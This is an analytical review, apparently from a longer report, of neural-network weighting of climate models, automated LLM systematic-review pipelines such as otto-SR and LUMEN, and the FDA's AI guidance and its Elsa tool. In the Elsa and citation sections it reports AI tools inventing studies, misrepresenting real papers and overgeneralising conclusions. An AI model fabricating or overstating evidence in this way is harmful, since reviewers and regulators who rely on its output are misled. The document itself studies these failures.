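The formula gives each model one weight for the whole world, although a model may be good in the tropics and poor at the poles. Sengupta, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembling geophysical models with Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained neural networks to choose weights for each place and month. They applied this to 15 models of the ozone layer:

observed ozone = Σ (weight × model's ozone) + bias + noise

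The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the bias term accounts for places where every model is wrong. Sengupta and colleagues trained 65 networks from different random starting assumptions. The networks give similar answers where observations are plentiful but differ more where observations are missing, and the combined estimate is less certain there.

Some real observations were withheld for testing. The table gives the typical error in Dobson units, a measure of the ozone in a column of air.

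| Withheld observations | Equal votes | One weight per model | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last three years | 15.7 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| South polar region | 30.5 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| North polar region | 8.8 | 12.3 | 4.7 |

The networks performed best in every comparison, while conventional weighting did worse than equal weighting around the North Pole. Because the weights are visible, scientists can see which models the networks rely on. For example, one model supplied about half of the estimate for the South Pole in winter. The networks' uncertainty ranges were slightly too narrow, since only 87 percent of the withheld north polar observations were within two standard deviations of the estimate, rather than the expected 95 percent or so.

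These tests don't show that the method would improve a projection for 2100. The networks predicted only three years ahead, and the modellers had continually steered the simulations towards the weather observed at the time, which is impossible for the future. Sengupta and colleagues warn about predictions that are highly certain but wrong.

*Regional climate projections using a deep-learning-based model-ranking and downscaling framework* (2025) describes a neural network that sets the weight of each performance measure for European climate zones and seasons. The method then ranks the CMIP6 models by how close they are to a hypothetical model with the best score on every measure and how far they are from one with the worst. This removes some of the analyst's discretion. But the network learns from the past, and Brunner and colleagues caution that a better match with the past doesn't necessarily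 mean a better projection.

*Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) uses a purely statistical method to estimate how much warming follows from a given amount of carbon dioxide emissions. It weights models by how well they predict observations that were not used to fit them. This is a harder test than fitting the whole record, but it still covers only the past.

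In *Transferring climate change physical knowledge*, Immorlano, Eyring and colleagues (2023) replace weights with transfer learning, which means training a network on one task and then adjusting it for a related one. They trained a separate neural network to imitate each of 22 CMIP6 models in each of three scenarios. Each network takes one number, the year's greenhouse gases and other influences expressed as an equivalent level of carbon dioxide, and produces a map of that year's temperatures. They then trained the networks further on observed temperature maps from 1979 to 2022. This second step is meant to correct the networks' errors while preserving what they learned from the climate models about long-term warming.

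After this second round of training, the networks projected nearly the same global warming, whichever model they had started from. For 2098 in the intermediate scenario, they projected 2.61 degrees (2.36 to 3.03), compared with 2.98 (2.28 to 4.13) for the original models weighted equally. Their range for the last two decades of the century is 54 percent narrower than the IPCC's. These projections would also give planners much firmer dates. Immorlano and colleagues expect the world to pass 2 degrees between 2049 and 2068 in this scenario, whereas the IPCC's range runs from the late 2030s to the 2080s.

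The 90 percent range that Immorlano and colleagues report for the real world, 0.67 degrees wide, may be too narrow. All the networks have the same design and learned from the same observations, so it isn't surprising that they agree, and they could all be wrong in the same way. When the researchers treated each climate model in turn as the truth, the networks' average projection missed by a mean of 0.28 degrees. If such errors follow a bell curve around zero, a 90 percent range would have to be about 1.2 degrees wide.

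This is a rough calculation, and the real climate may be easier to project than the more extreme models in the test. But in the test the networks had simulated data from 1850 onwards, whereas they had only 44 years of real observations. The single input number also does not show where air pollution occurs. Pollution particles cool some regions more than others, which Immorlano and colleagues leave to future work.

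For its global temperature ranges in the Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC used the three simpler constraints and the emulator. It used none of these neural-network methods, and most of this work came later. Immorlano and colleagues' paper appeared in a journal in 2025, in time for the next report's writing teams to consider it. Researchers are also extending such methods to quantities that are harder to constrain, as in *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections* (2026).

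### What a model-as-truth test can't detect

Brunner and colleagues chose their weighting settings with CMIP6 models, then tested them by treating each of 27 older CMIP5 models in turn as the truth and excluding its direct successors from the ensemble. Weighting improved the median projection score by 12 to 22 percent, depending on the scenario and period. In about 15 percent of cases it made the projection worse, by up to about 25 percent. With one Japanese model as the truth, for instance, weighting lowered the projected warming, but that model warmed more than the unweighted average.

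Passing the test shows that a method can infer one model's future from its past with the help of similar models. Applying the method to the real world requires assuming that the Earth behaves like another member of the ensemble. But the models seem to share a flaw in at least one region. Immorlano and colleagues point out that most models project faster warming in the eastern tropical Pacific than in the west, while observations since the mid-twentieth century show the opposite. If every model is wrong about this, so is any model that the test treats as the truth, and a weighting method can pass without correcting the error.

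Near-copies also make the test too easy, because closely related models predict each other's simulated futures unusually well. When Knutti and colleagues allowed only one model per institution in their study of Arctic sea ice, the smallest acceptable s_D rose from 0.37 to 0.57, and the projected ranges widened by about 20 percent.

Modelling groups also adjust their models to match historical observations, and analysts then weight the models by how well they match the same observations. A good match may show only that a group tuned its model well. Immorlano and colleagues answer that a neural network can extract more from the data, because each climate model can use the data only within the limits of its own structure. That may explain why their regional patterns improve, but it doesn't show that their uncertainty range is wide enough. They also concede that correcting errors in past temperatures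 doesn't necessarily correct errors in future ones.

Knutti and colleagues explain why it rarely works to weight models using data up to 1990 and then check the projection against what happened afterwards. The early data are short and noisy, a few decades may be too little time for warming to stand out from natural variation, and developers already know what happened after 1990. There is also only one Earth, so a good projection could be luck. The IPCC cites evidence that climate models since about 1970 have projected global warming reasonably well, once researchers account for differences between assumed and actual influences such as greenhouse gases. This is a good reason to trust the models as a group, but it is little help in deciding which of them deserve more weight.

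### The case for equal votes

Weighting all models equally is easy to explain and leaves no settings for an analyst to adjust, whether by accident or to get a preferred answer. Modelling groups and governments may also object if an international assessment effectively excludes their country's model, and Knutti and colleagues count this political problem among the main arguments against unequal weighting.

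Wrong weights can make an average less accurate than equal weights would. Suppose ten independent models are equally good, and an analyst mistakenly gives one of them half the total weight. The effective number of models, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls from 10 to 3.6, and the random error in the average grows by about two-thirds. Knutti and colleagues reply that irrelevant performance measures amount to random weights, which have little effect on the average of a large ensemble. That is true if the weights stay fairly even, but a small s_D can concentrate them on a few models even in a large ensemble.

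Arctic sea ice provides evidence both for and against weighting models equally. A model that has already lost its summer ice can't show when the real ice will disappear, so giving it equal weight makes little sense. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report therefore selected five models for this question and projected a practically ice-free September between 2040 and 2060 with very high emissions. Later research found that natural variability had influenced the selection. Some models were probably selected because their random fluctuations happened to resemble the observed ones.

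For global temperature, the evidence favours some form of weighting or constraint. Past and future warming are clearly physically linked, several methods give similar answers, and independent evidence about climate sensitivity also suggests that the warming projected by the hottest models is unlikely. The case is much weaker for rainfall, winds and regional extremes. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) calls equal weighting suboptimal but reports that it is still the prevailing practice, with no consensus on how to use present-day observations to constrain projections more broadly. Model rankings also change between variables, so weights that work for temperature may be wrong for rainfall.

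Knutti and colleagues recommend publishing the unweighted result next to the weighted one and repeating the analysis with different measures, datasets and periods. If the result changes a lot, the weighting is probably too aggressive. This advice is even more important for weights learned by a neural network, which involves many more choices than a formula with two settings.

### Emissions scenarios

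Assessments also use large sets of emissions scenarios, which teams produce with models of the economy and energy use. These sets have the same problem with duplicates. If one team submits 80 scenarios that remove an average of 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and four other teams submit five each that remove 5 billion, the overall average is 9 billion tonnes. If each team counts equally, it is 6 billion. An analyst could use the independence half of Knutti and colleagues' formula to reduce this effect, but the performance half has no clear equivalent, because future emissions depend on what governments and companies decide to do. Scientists still make rough judgements of likelihood. For example, Immorlano and colleagues focus on the intermediate scenario because they consider lower emissions more likely than the very high scenario by the end of the century. But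 the share of scenarios that meet a climate target is not the probability of meeting it, since teams often design scenarios to reach that target.

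## Automated reviews from search to written conclusion

Most of the tools described so far do one step of a review, and a person takes over from there. Since 2025, several teams have chained LLMs so that the output of each step feeds the next, in some cases from the search strategy to a draft manuscript. The best-known of these systems, otto-SR, reproduced 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. People may not look at the intermediate results, so a mistake in an early step can affect everything after it. The written summary can also overstate a result that every earlier step got right.

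### The steps of an automated run

Huang and Lin (2026), in *LUMEN*, describe a system that covers the whole process. A researcher supplies the question, and 11 LLM agents do the rest:

1. **Planning:** Claude Sonnet 4.6 turns the question into a search strategy and screening criteria.
2. **Retrieval:** The program searches four databases and removes duplicates.
3. **Screening:** Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini each score every title and abstract on a five-point scale. Claude settles disagreements, leaning towards inclusion, and then checks the full papers.
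4. **Extraction:** Gemini reads each included paper three times, and GPT-5.4 settles any differences between the three readings.
5. **Analysis:** Claude proposes which results to combine, and ordinary statistical software combines them.
6. **Drafting:** Claude writes the manuscript, and GPT-5.4 checks its citation markers.

Huang and Lin ran the system on five medical questions that published meta-analyses had already answered. Each run took less than 11 hours and cost between $19 and $29 in model fees. All 13 outcomes they could compare pointed in the same direction as the published ones, and the pooled results for a group of large heart failure trials were within 1 percent of the published values. That is encouraging, but a system that got the direction right only 80 percent of the time would get all 13 right about once in 18 attempts.

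With the triple reading, the system produced 34 analyses that could be pooled. When Claude extracted the data in a single pass, there were only six, largely because it copied each paper's name for an outcome word for word, and the software then treated one outcome as several. Gemini in a single pass produced 22, but one reversed the direction of the effect, giving an odds ratio of 0.88 instead of 2.15 for a bile-duct outcome of gallbladder surgery.

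*meta-pipe* describes a similar system that stops at five points so a person can decide matters such as the eligibility criteria or the GRADE ratings. Its developers have no accuracy data yet.

### otto-SR

Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, automated less of the review process than Huang and Lin did but tested their system on far more data. According to the project's website (otto-SR, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*), a user uploads the records from a search. Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the papers from PDF to structured text, GPT-4.1 screens abstracts and full papers, and o3-mini-high extracts the data. All three models are now well behind the best available.

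In the first two tests, graduate-level researchers did the same work as otto-SR:

| Task | Material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% recall, 97.9% specificity | 81.7% recall, 98.1% specificity |
| Data extraction | 4,495 items from 495 studies | 93.1% accuracy | 79.7% accuracy |

In a 2026 conference abstract, also titled *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao calls this performance "superhuman". Otto-SR did outperform the human pairs in the test, but their recall of 81.7 percent is low for two reviewers. Elicit, a company that sells a competing tool, reports 98 percent recall for two people screening abstracts. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Cao and colleagues scored screening against the reviews' decisions after full-text reading. Still, a team of experienced reviewers who know their topic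 would probably have come closer to otto-SR.

Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analyses of all 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's journal, starting from 146,276 records. They report that otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review, with an upper quartile of 0.25. For 12 reviews, the usual quartile calculation gives 0.25 only if nine reviews lost no studies and three lost at least one.

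Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers had found 64. Some of the additional studies may have appeared after the original searches, since otto-SR also updated the reviews. But according to the website, the original reviewers had probably missed a median of two studies per review. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it.

Two people checked all discrepancies, presumably in far less time than a full review would take, and the new meta-analyses used human-verified data. The changed results are therefore good evidence of what otto-SR can do with two human checkers, but weaker evidence of what it would have concluded alone.

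The website equates the two-day run with about 12 work-years of traditional work. That estimate may be too high. At the 1,100 hours per review that *meta-pipe* cites, 12 reviews would take about seven work-years, which is still far longer than two days.

Justin Clark, who studies review automation at Bond University, objected that otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review". *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025) reproduces his comments from a news story in *Nature*. Clark pointed out that otto-SR did not design the review, search for studies, judge risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. Cao and colleagues have since added a test of risk-of-bias ratings. Clark also expected that a system able to generate a review from scratch was more than a couple of years away. That forecast already looks too cautious, at least for drafts, because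 LUMEN produced complete ones about a year later.

Other criticisms concern the evidence. *meta-pipe* notes that Cao and colleagues used an LLM as a judge in their evaluation. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the tests. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a librarian's page, describes the tool as unreleased as of 2026, and its compiler talked to the developers but still could not assess it. More broadly, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, who include Cao, conclude in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* that studies of LLMs in reviews rarely report verifiable safeguards.

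### ReviewPilot and general research assistants

*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed mainly to make automated reviews easy to inspect. The system searches for studies, screens them and extracts their data, but does not pool results or write a manuscript. It gives a one-sentence reason for every screening decision and links extracted values to quotations from the source paper. Researchers can overrule any decision, and the system keeps the original next to the correction.

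ReviewPilot's records are less complete than they look. It labels a value "verified" if it finds the quotation in the paper, even if the quotation doesn't support the value. If it can't find the quotation cited for an exclusion, it flags the record for human review, but the record stays excluded unless someone reverses the decision.

Xue and colleagues tested screening on 5,614 records from epidemiological reviews by a group at Imperial College London. They compared ReviewPilot with AgentSLR, a system that Padarha, Kearns and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews*. ReviewPilot had the better overall score with all three models they tried. But that score gives equal weight to relevant and irrelevant records, and Xue and colleagues don't report recall for the relevant ones alone. It can be worked out from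 three figures they do report:

recall = share of records kept + share of records that are irrelevant × (2 × average recall for the two classes − 1)

With GPT-6 Luna, for example, this gives 0.274 + 0.848 × (2 × 0.861 − 1) = 0.886.

| Model | ReviewPilot: records kept | ReviewPilot: recall | AgentSLR: records kept | AgentSLR: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27% | 89% | 33% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 26% | 87% | 33% | 91% |
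| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29% | 91% | 42% | 96% |

ReviewPilot scored higher because it rejected more irrelevant records, but it missed more relevant studies than AgentSLR did, and more than twice as many with GLM. A single plain prompt found 95 percent of the relevant records with DeepSeek and 97 percent with GLM, although it kept around half of all records. A Cochrane team would put recall first, so it might reasonably prefer the plain prompt. Xue and colleagues also refined ReviewPilot using scores on the same records, so it may do worse on a new review.

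General research assistants, such as the "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, leave much less to inspect. They search the web in several rounds and write a report with citations. Xue and colleagues point out that these assistants do not show which papers they excluded or why. A reader can check the studies in the report but can't sample the rejected ones to estimate recall.

Reviewers who spoke to The New Republic for *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* also objected that the same question can lead an assistant to different studies on different days. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at a Texas A&M library, said that AI gives a "false sense that everything has been searched", even though the tools lack access to some databases. The answer may still be stable when the evidence is overwhelming. The magazine's writer asked Elicit several times, in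 different words, whether vaccines cause autism, and each time it reported that studies had found no link.

Commercial tools can keep records of their screening decisions, and leaving them out is a design choice. Elicit's systematic review product stores an exclusion reason and supporting quotations for every decision. A consensus body could refuse to rely on any review, automated or not, that lacks such records.

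### How errors compound

A system with 95 percent recall at each of three successive steps (searching, screening abstracts and screening full papers) ends up with 0.95³, or 86 percent, of the relevant studies. If it then extracts ten items from each study and gets each item right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right in 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent, of those studies. The system therefore finds a study and extracts all its items correctly for only about half of the relevant studies (0.86 × 0.60).

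The same calculation with otto-SR's results gives a similar answer. The extraction test covered about nine items per study. At 93.1 percent accuracy, all nine would be right in 53 percent of studies. With 96.7 percent recall as well, 51 percent of relevant studies would be both found and fully correct. For the people in the test, that figure would be only 11 percent. People also work in sequence, so their errors compound too, and compounding is not a reason to prefer them.

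Errors are not independent, because some papers are much harder to read than others. If all of otto-SR's mistakes were in the same few papers, about 90 percent of relevant studies would be found and fully correct. The true figure is between this and the estimate that assumes independent errors. Many mistakes, such as a wrong publication year, also have no effect on a pooled estimate, though swapping two groups can reverse it.

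*meta-pipe* has ten stages, and at 95 percent accuracy per stage only 60 percent of results would be free of errors. Its developers consider this estimate far too pessimistic. They argue that people correct errors at the decision points, that the statistical software adds no LLM errors, and that a wrongly rejected study is absent but does not corrupt the rest of the data. The first two reasons are sound if people do catch the errors. The third is only partly right, since a missing study can still shift the pooled estimate.

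The calculation also leaves out full-text retrieval, where systems can lose many studies. In two complete runs, ReviewPilot could not obtain the full text of 153 out of 980 papers (16 percent) and 336 out of 1,705 (20 percent). Unless researchers add the missing papers by hand, even perfect screening would leave only 80 to 84 percent of the selected papers for full-text extraction. The losses may be uneven, for instance if papers behind paywalls are harder to download.

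Multiplying percentages doesn't account for a mistake in the plan. If an LLM writes a search for "compression stockings" but omits "elastic hosiery", a term some researchers use instead, every later step can work perfectly on an incomplete set of studies. Adding a second LLM as a checker may not help much either. *meta-pipe* runs the same model twice on each abstract, which its developers acknowledge measures only how stable its decisions are. Huang and Lin compared three single models and their own combination of models on two screening datasets. In each dataset, all four missed the same study. Huang and Lin suspect that both studies were borderline.

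### Citations and conclusions in the written text

An LLM that writes from memory can invent references, and some of these have reached government reports. In *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models*, Asai and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, invented citations 78 to 90 percent of the time. Their system, OpenScholar, uses retrieval, and its citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. Teams can therefore largely avoid invented references by using retrieval and checking each reference against a database.

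A real reference that does not support its sentence is harder to catch than a fabricated one, because someone has to read the paper. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, warns that tools that cite their sources can still misrepresent them. When researchers checked some of ReviewPilot's output against the papers, they removed several labels that the papers did not support.

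Automated reviews can prevent misreported numbers more easily than exaggerated claims. *meta-pipe* copies pooled estimates directly from the statistical software's files, so the drafting model never retypes them. This prevents wrong risk ratios, but the model can still overstate what a correct one shows. The system also scans the draft for 12 patterns of exaggerated claims, although nobody has measured how many exaggerations it catches.

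Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured such exaggeration in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts, and counted a summary as overgeneralised if its conclusion was broader than the original's. They looked for three kinds of change, which a trial of stockings can illustrate:

- **Dropping the limits on who was studied:** "stockings reduced clots in 200 healthy travellers" becomes "stockings reduce clots in travellers".
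- **Moving from past to present tense:** "reduced" becomes "reduce", which turns one trial's result into a general fact.
- **Turning a finding into advice:** "fewer travellers had clots" becomes "travellers should wear stockings".

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in LLM summaries as in those by human experts (odds ratio 4.85, interval 3.06 to 7.70). The models overgeneralised more when asked to avoid inaccuracies.

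A broader claim is not necessarily false, and scientists often use the present tense for results they consider well established. But a summary that omits who the participants were can hide the indirectness that would lower a GRADE rating. If thousands of summaries do this, the literature will seem to apply more widely than it does, and averaging across them won't correct the error.

All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But the newer models in the test tended to overgeneralise more than the older ones, so a team shouldn't assume that a more capable model writes more careful conclusions. The team can easily check this by comparing a sample of summaries with the abstracts.

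### Confidence ratings

IPCC authors attach a confidence level to most findings, and an LLM could in principle suggest one. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) made an early test of this in *ClimateX*. They collected 8,094 statements from the latest IPCC reports, removed the confidence levels, and asked models to rate a test sample as low, medium, high or very high confidence. The best accuracy was 47 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The models consistently chose too high a level for statements that IPCC authors had rated low or medium.

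The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used models from 2023. It also tested a different task from that of IPCC authors, who rate the evidence itself. The models received a sentence without the studies behind it, so they had to rely on its wording or on what they had learned about the topic in training.

Repeating the test with a current model would be easy, but the results would be hard to interpret. The reports have been public for years, so their ratings may be in the model's training data. A better test would give a model the literature behind findings in the coming Seventh Assessment Report and record its ratings before publication. Several groups of authors should also rate the same findings independently. If they agreed with each other only 70 percent of the time, it would be unreasonable to expect a model to agree with them more often.

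The steering committee behind the IPCC briefing of February 2026 writes that general-purpose LLMs still tend to be overconfident, and that specialised models struggle with the reasoning behind IPCC ratings. GRADE ratings may be easier to automate because the procedure is more structured. Both LUMEN and *meta-pipe* suggest GRADE ratings, but neither team has published a test of how good those ratings are.

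### Are the limits inherent?

The committee lists seven things AI "cannot do", including assigning confidence ratings, and considers them all inherent limits. The table shows the committee's claims next to recent results and arguments.

| According to the committee, AI cannot | What bears on the claim |
|---|---|
| Replace expert judgement on scientific quality | otto-SR agreed closely with human risk-of-bias ratings |
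| Assess causation or resolve genuine scientific disagreement | The committee accepts that AI can assess which side has more published support |
| Understand context beyond its training data | Retrieval gives a model papers that it never saw in training |
| Assign confidence or likelihood ratings | Overconfidence is measurable, and developers can try to correct it |
| Navigate value-laden questions | Partly a matter of who is entitled to decide |
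| Ensure its own transparency or auditability | ReviewPilot logs its decisions, but nobody can fully explain a model's internal workings |
| Function without human direction | LUMEN went from a question to a draft, but a person chose the question |

Cao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the first claim. They compared otto-SR's risk-of-bias ratings for 345 studies with the original reviewers' ratings, which people had first rechecked without knowing their source. Agreement was 0.98 for randomised trials, 0.95 for non-randomised studies and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests.

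Compared with the kappas of around 0.2 in earlier studies, these figures look more impressive than they are, because Cao and colleagues used a different statistic, Gwet's AC2. It gives partial credit for near misses and stays high when most studies have the same rating. The two reviewers in the earlier example agreed on 90 of 100 trials but had a kappa of only 0.44, whereas the unweighted version of Gwet's statistic is 0.88 for the same ratings. Even so, the result would be hard to explain if LLMs were inherently unable to assess how rigorous a study is. But it doesn't show that an LLM would notice a flaw that isn't on the checklist.

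The claim about training data is the weakest. The committee argues, for example, that a model trained on literature from before 2020 cannot meaningfully assess climate phenomena first observed in 2024 or 2025. But a system with retrieval can read the 2025 papers, much as a scientist who trained before 2020 would. It is an open but testable question whether the system draws sensible conclusions from them.

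The committee also objects that the same query may produce different results over time, but its remedy for this problem in classifiers is to freeze the model and keep versions of the data. An IPCC team could do the same with an LLM whose weights it has downloaded, which would remove most of the variation.

Huang and Lin make a similar claim about the limits of automation. In one of the published reviews they tried to match, the reviewers had split patients into those whose sleep scores improved by more than half and those whose scores did not, to make the trials more comparable. Huang and Lin call this a clinical judgement that no extraction algorithm can replicate. An extraction program would not make this split unprompted, but nothing obvious prevents a planning model from suggesting it. A better reason to involve a person is that such a choice can change the result, and someone should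 have to defend it.

Al Khourdajie's distinction is more useful than the committee's list. He divides the limits of LLMs that communicate IPCC findings into "addressable" ones, which need technical solutions, and "inherent" ones, which need governance. He also writes that literature tools "currently" cannot appraise a study's quality or weigh conflicting findings, so he allows for progress that the committee rules out.

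For whole reviews, the addressable limits would include missed studies, unsupported citations, overgeneralised summaries and probably overconfident ratings. Teams can measure all of these and compare them with human performance. Human authors have limits too. Al Khourdajie cites an estimate that the studies in IPCC reports amounted to 60 percent of the indexed climate literature at the time of the first assessment, but only about 15 percent by the sixth. Accountability is an inherent limit, because a model can't answer to 195 governments for deciding which risks a summary should emphasise, however accurate it becomes.

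## AI tools inside regulatory agencies

AI can affect a regulator's decision when companies use it to produce the evidence they submit, or when agency staff use it to read that evidence and the published literature. Agencies have generally written more about what they expect from companies than about their own tools. An agency can demand documentation from companies because they need its approval, but no outside body has to approve the AI tools that the agency gives its reviewers.

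Errors in the agency's tool can still spread further than errors in a company's model, which affect that company's products. If the agency's tool regularly misses one kind of side effect, it could miss it in every application it helps to review.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the clearest example of this imbalance. In January 2025, it published detailed draft guidance on how companies should justify their AI models, and five months later it gave its own staff an LLM called Elsa.

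### The FDA's seven steps for companies

The FDA's drug centre has received more than 800 submissions with AI components since 2016, mostly for cancer drugs. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official now at the research contractor Parexel, gave this figure in Eglovitch (2025), *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity on its approach*. Companies use AI for many tasks, including selecting patients for trials, predicting outcomes and monitoring safety after approval.

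FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) asks a company to go through seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use: what the model will do, how the company will use its output, and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible in that context.
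5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

A model can be safe in one context of use and dangerous in another. Model risk combines model influence, which is how much the answer depends on the model rather than on other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong answer could do.

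The guidance illustrates this with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials all participants stayed under observation for 24 hours. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. Since the model alone would decide, and a mistake could be fatal, the model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, and so is the model risk. For Drug B, an AI system checks photographs of every vial for the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, which lowers the model's influence and reduces the risk to medium.

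The same reasoning applies to evidence synthesis. Suppose a company has an LLM screen 10,000 abstracts for reports that its drug damages the liver. If nobody reads the rejected records, the model's influence is high. Checking a sample of them, as in the Drug B example, would be a less reliable way to lower the risk here. Relevant studies are much rarer than faulty vials in a bad batch, so a sample of a few hundred records could easily contain none of the missed ones. A person who independently screened all the records would reduce the model's influence far more.

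For step 4, the FDA wants companies to test the model on data they did not use to develop it and to report confidence intervals. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together. Several of the evaluations of review tools described earlier would not meet the FDA's standard for test data, because researchers had refined their prompts on the same records they used for scoring. The FDA may ask for very little of this information about a low-risk model and all of it about a high-risk one.

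A model that fails at step 7 may still be usable. The company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously or develop it with more data, add controls, or change the modelling approach. Otherwise it has to revise or abandon the context of use.

The guidance doesn't cover drug discovery, or operational tasks, such as drafting a submission, that don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Whether it covers an AI-assisted literature review depends on how the AI is used. An LLM that polishes the text is only drafting, but one that selects which safety studies to include is arguably producing evidence.

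The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026 (Drug Discovery News, *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*), and even a final version would not be legally binding. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions and more* (2026) reports that the drug centre also planned a supplement on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical investigations. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice, a trade publication, that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year.

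In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) agreed on ten principles for companies that use AI to develop drugs. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists the principles among its publications. They include a clear context of use and testing in proportion to risk, so they broadly follow the draft, but they are much shorter and don't include instructions for carrying out a test.

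### Elsa and the invented studies

The FDA launched Elsa, an AI tool, in June 2025 to help staff read, write and summarise. Its original tasks included summarising side-effect reports, comparing drug labels, reviewing trial protocols and choosing which facilities to inspect first (Athni, 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*). Some employees found it accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*).

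Later that month, Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff work on documents, because the system forces it to cite them. According to RAPS's *FDA* (2025), he later clarified that this applied only when staff used Elsa with document libraries. Without them, it could hallucinate like any other LLM.

In July 2025, three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool, had cited studies that did not exist and misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One source said that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." NBC Palm Springs' *Your Health Today* (2025), which carried a version of the CNN story, adds that Elsa could not open many of the documents that reviewers need to judge whether a product is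 safe and effective.

Three employees' accounts can establish that the problem occurs, but not how often. Walsh had said that Elsa had about 6,000 weekly users. His clarified statement could still be true if the staff who received invented studies had asked Elsa questions without connecting it to a library. The misrepresented studies are harder to explain away, because requiring Elsa to cite a document doesn't ensure that the document supports the claim.

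Walsh acknowledged the problem, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, replied that staff did not have to use Elsa. He also told CNN that most of them used it for its "organization abilities", such as finding studies and summarising meetings. But he had earlier said it would revolutionise drug approvals, according to NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*.

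Mistakes in finding studies can do harm, because a reviewer can't weigh a study that the search missed. Making Elsa optional for reviewers also does little to protect companies, since an applicant may not know whether its own reviewer used it.

By December 2025, the FDA said more than 70 percent of its staff were using Elsa voluntarily. In April 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., testified that more than 90 percent of FDA reviewers were using AI, according to Sidley's *FDA’s Elsa at Eleven Months*. These figures could include both staff who used Elsa once to summarise a meeting and staff who rely on it every day to look for side effects. Nathan Brown, a lawyer who advises drug companies, said he did not know exactly what the 70 percent figure meant.

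### Elsa in 2026

In May 2026, the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data systems. Staff previously uploaded documents to each chat. Elsa can now search the agency's records directly, analyse data, draw charts and generate documents, and staff can use it to build their own agents.

This could save a lot of time. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026), an account for the law firm Skadden, reports officials' estimate that staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information they needed for a review. The officials also described safeguards, saying that Elsa retrieves passages from chosen datasets and records their sources, and that its developers don't train it on companies' data.

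The FDA uses AI to help assess from published literature how toxic substances are. Steven Musser, a senior food scientist at the agency, warned the same audience that AI does not assess the quality of the evidence. It might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three found it safe, without accounting for how good any of them are. If the 100 papers all relied on one flawed dataset, they would share its error, and the three could be right.

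Musser's statement fairly describes a tool that only summarises, but it is too sweeping as a claim about AI in general, since otto-SR's risk-of-bias ratings agreed closely with people's. An FDA toxicologist would still need evidence that Elsa can match people's ratings before relying on it to assess risk of bias.

By July 2026, the people who introduced Elsa had left the FDA, including Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer, and Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that it was unclear who governed AI across the agency. The FDA later appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. In November 2026, the agency still described a regulatory framework for AI as a priority (FDA, 2026). It now calls AI "super intelligence", as an executive order requires, but the new name doesn't reflect any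 change in what Elsa can do.

### Would Elsa pass the FDA's own test?

*FDA Announces AI Councils Amid Calls for Greater Agency Transparency* (2025), published by the law firm Akin Gump within weeks of Elsa's launch, describes industry concern that the tool might not have met the FDA's own expectations for validation, governance and transparency.

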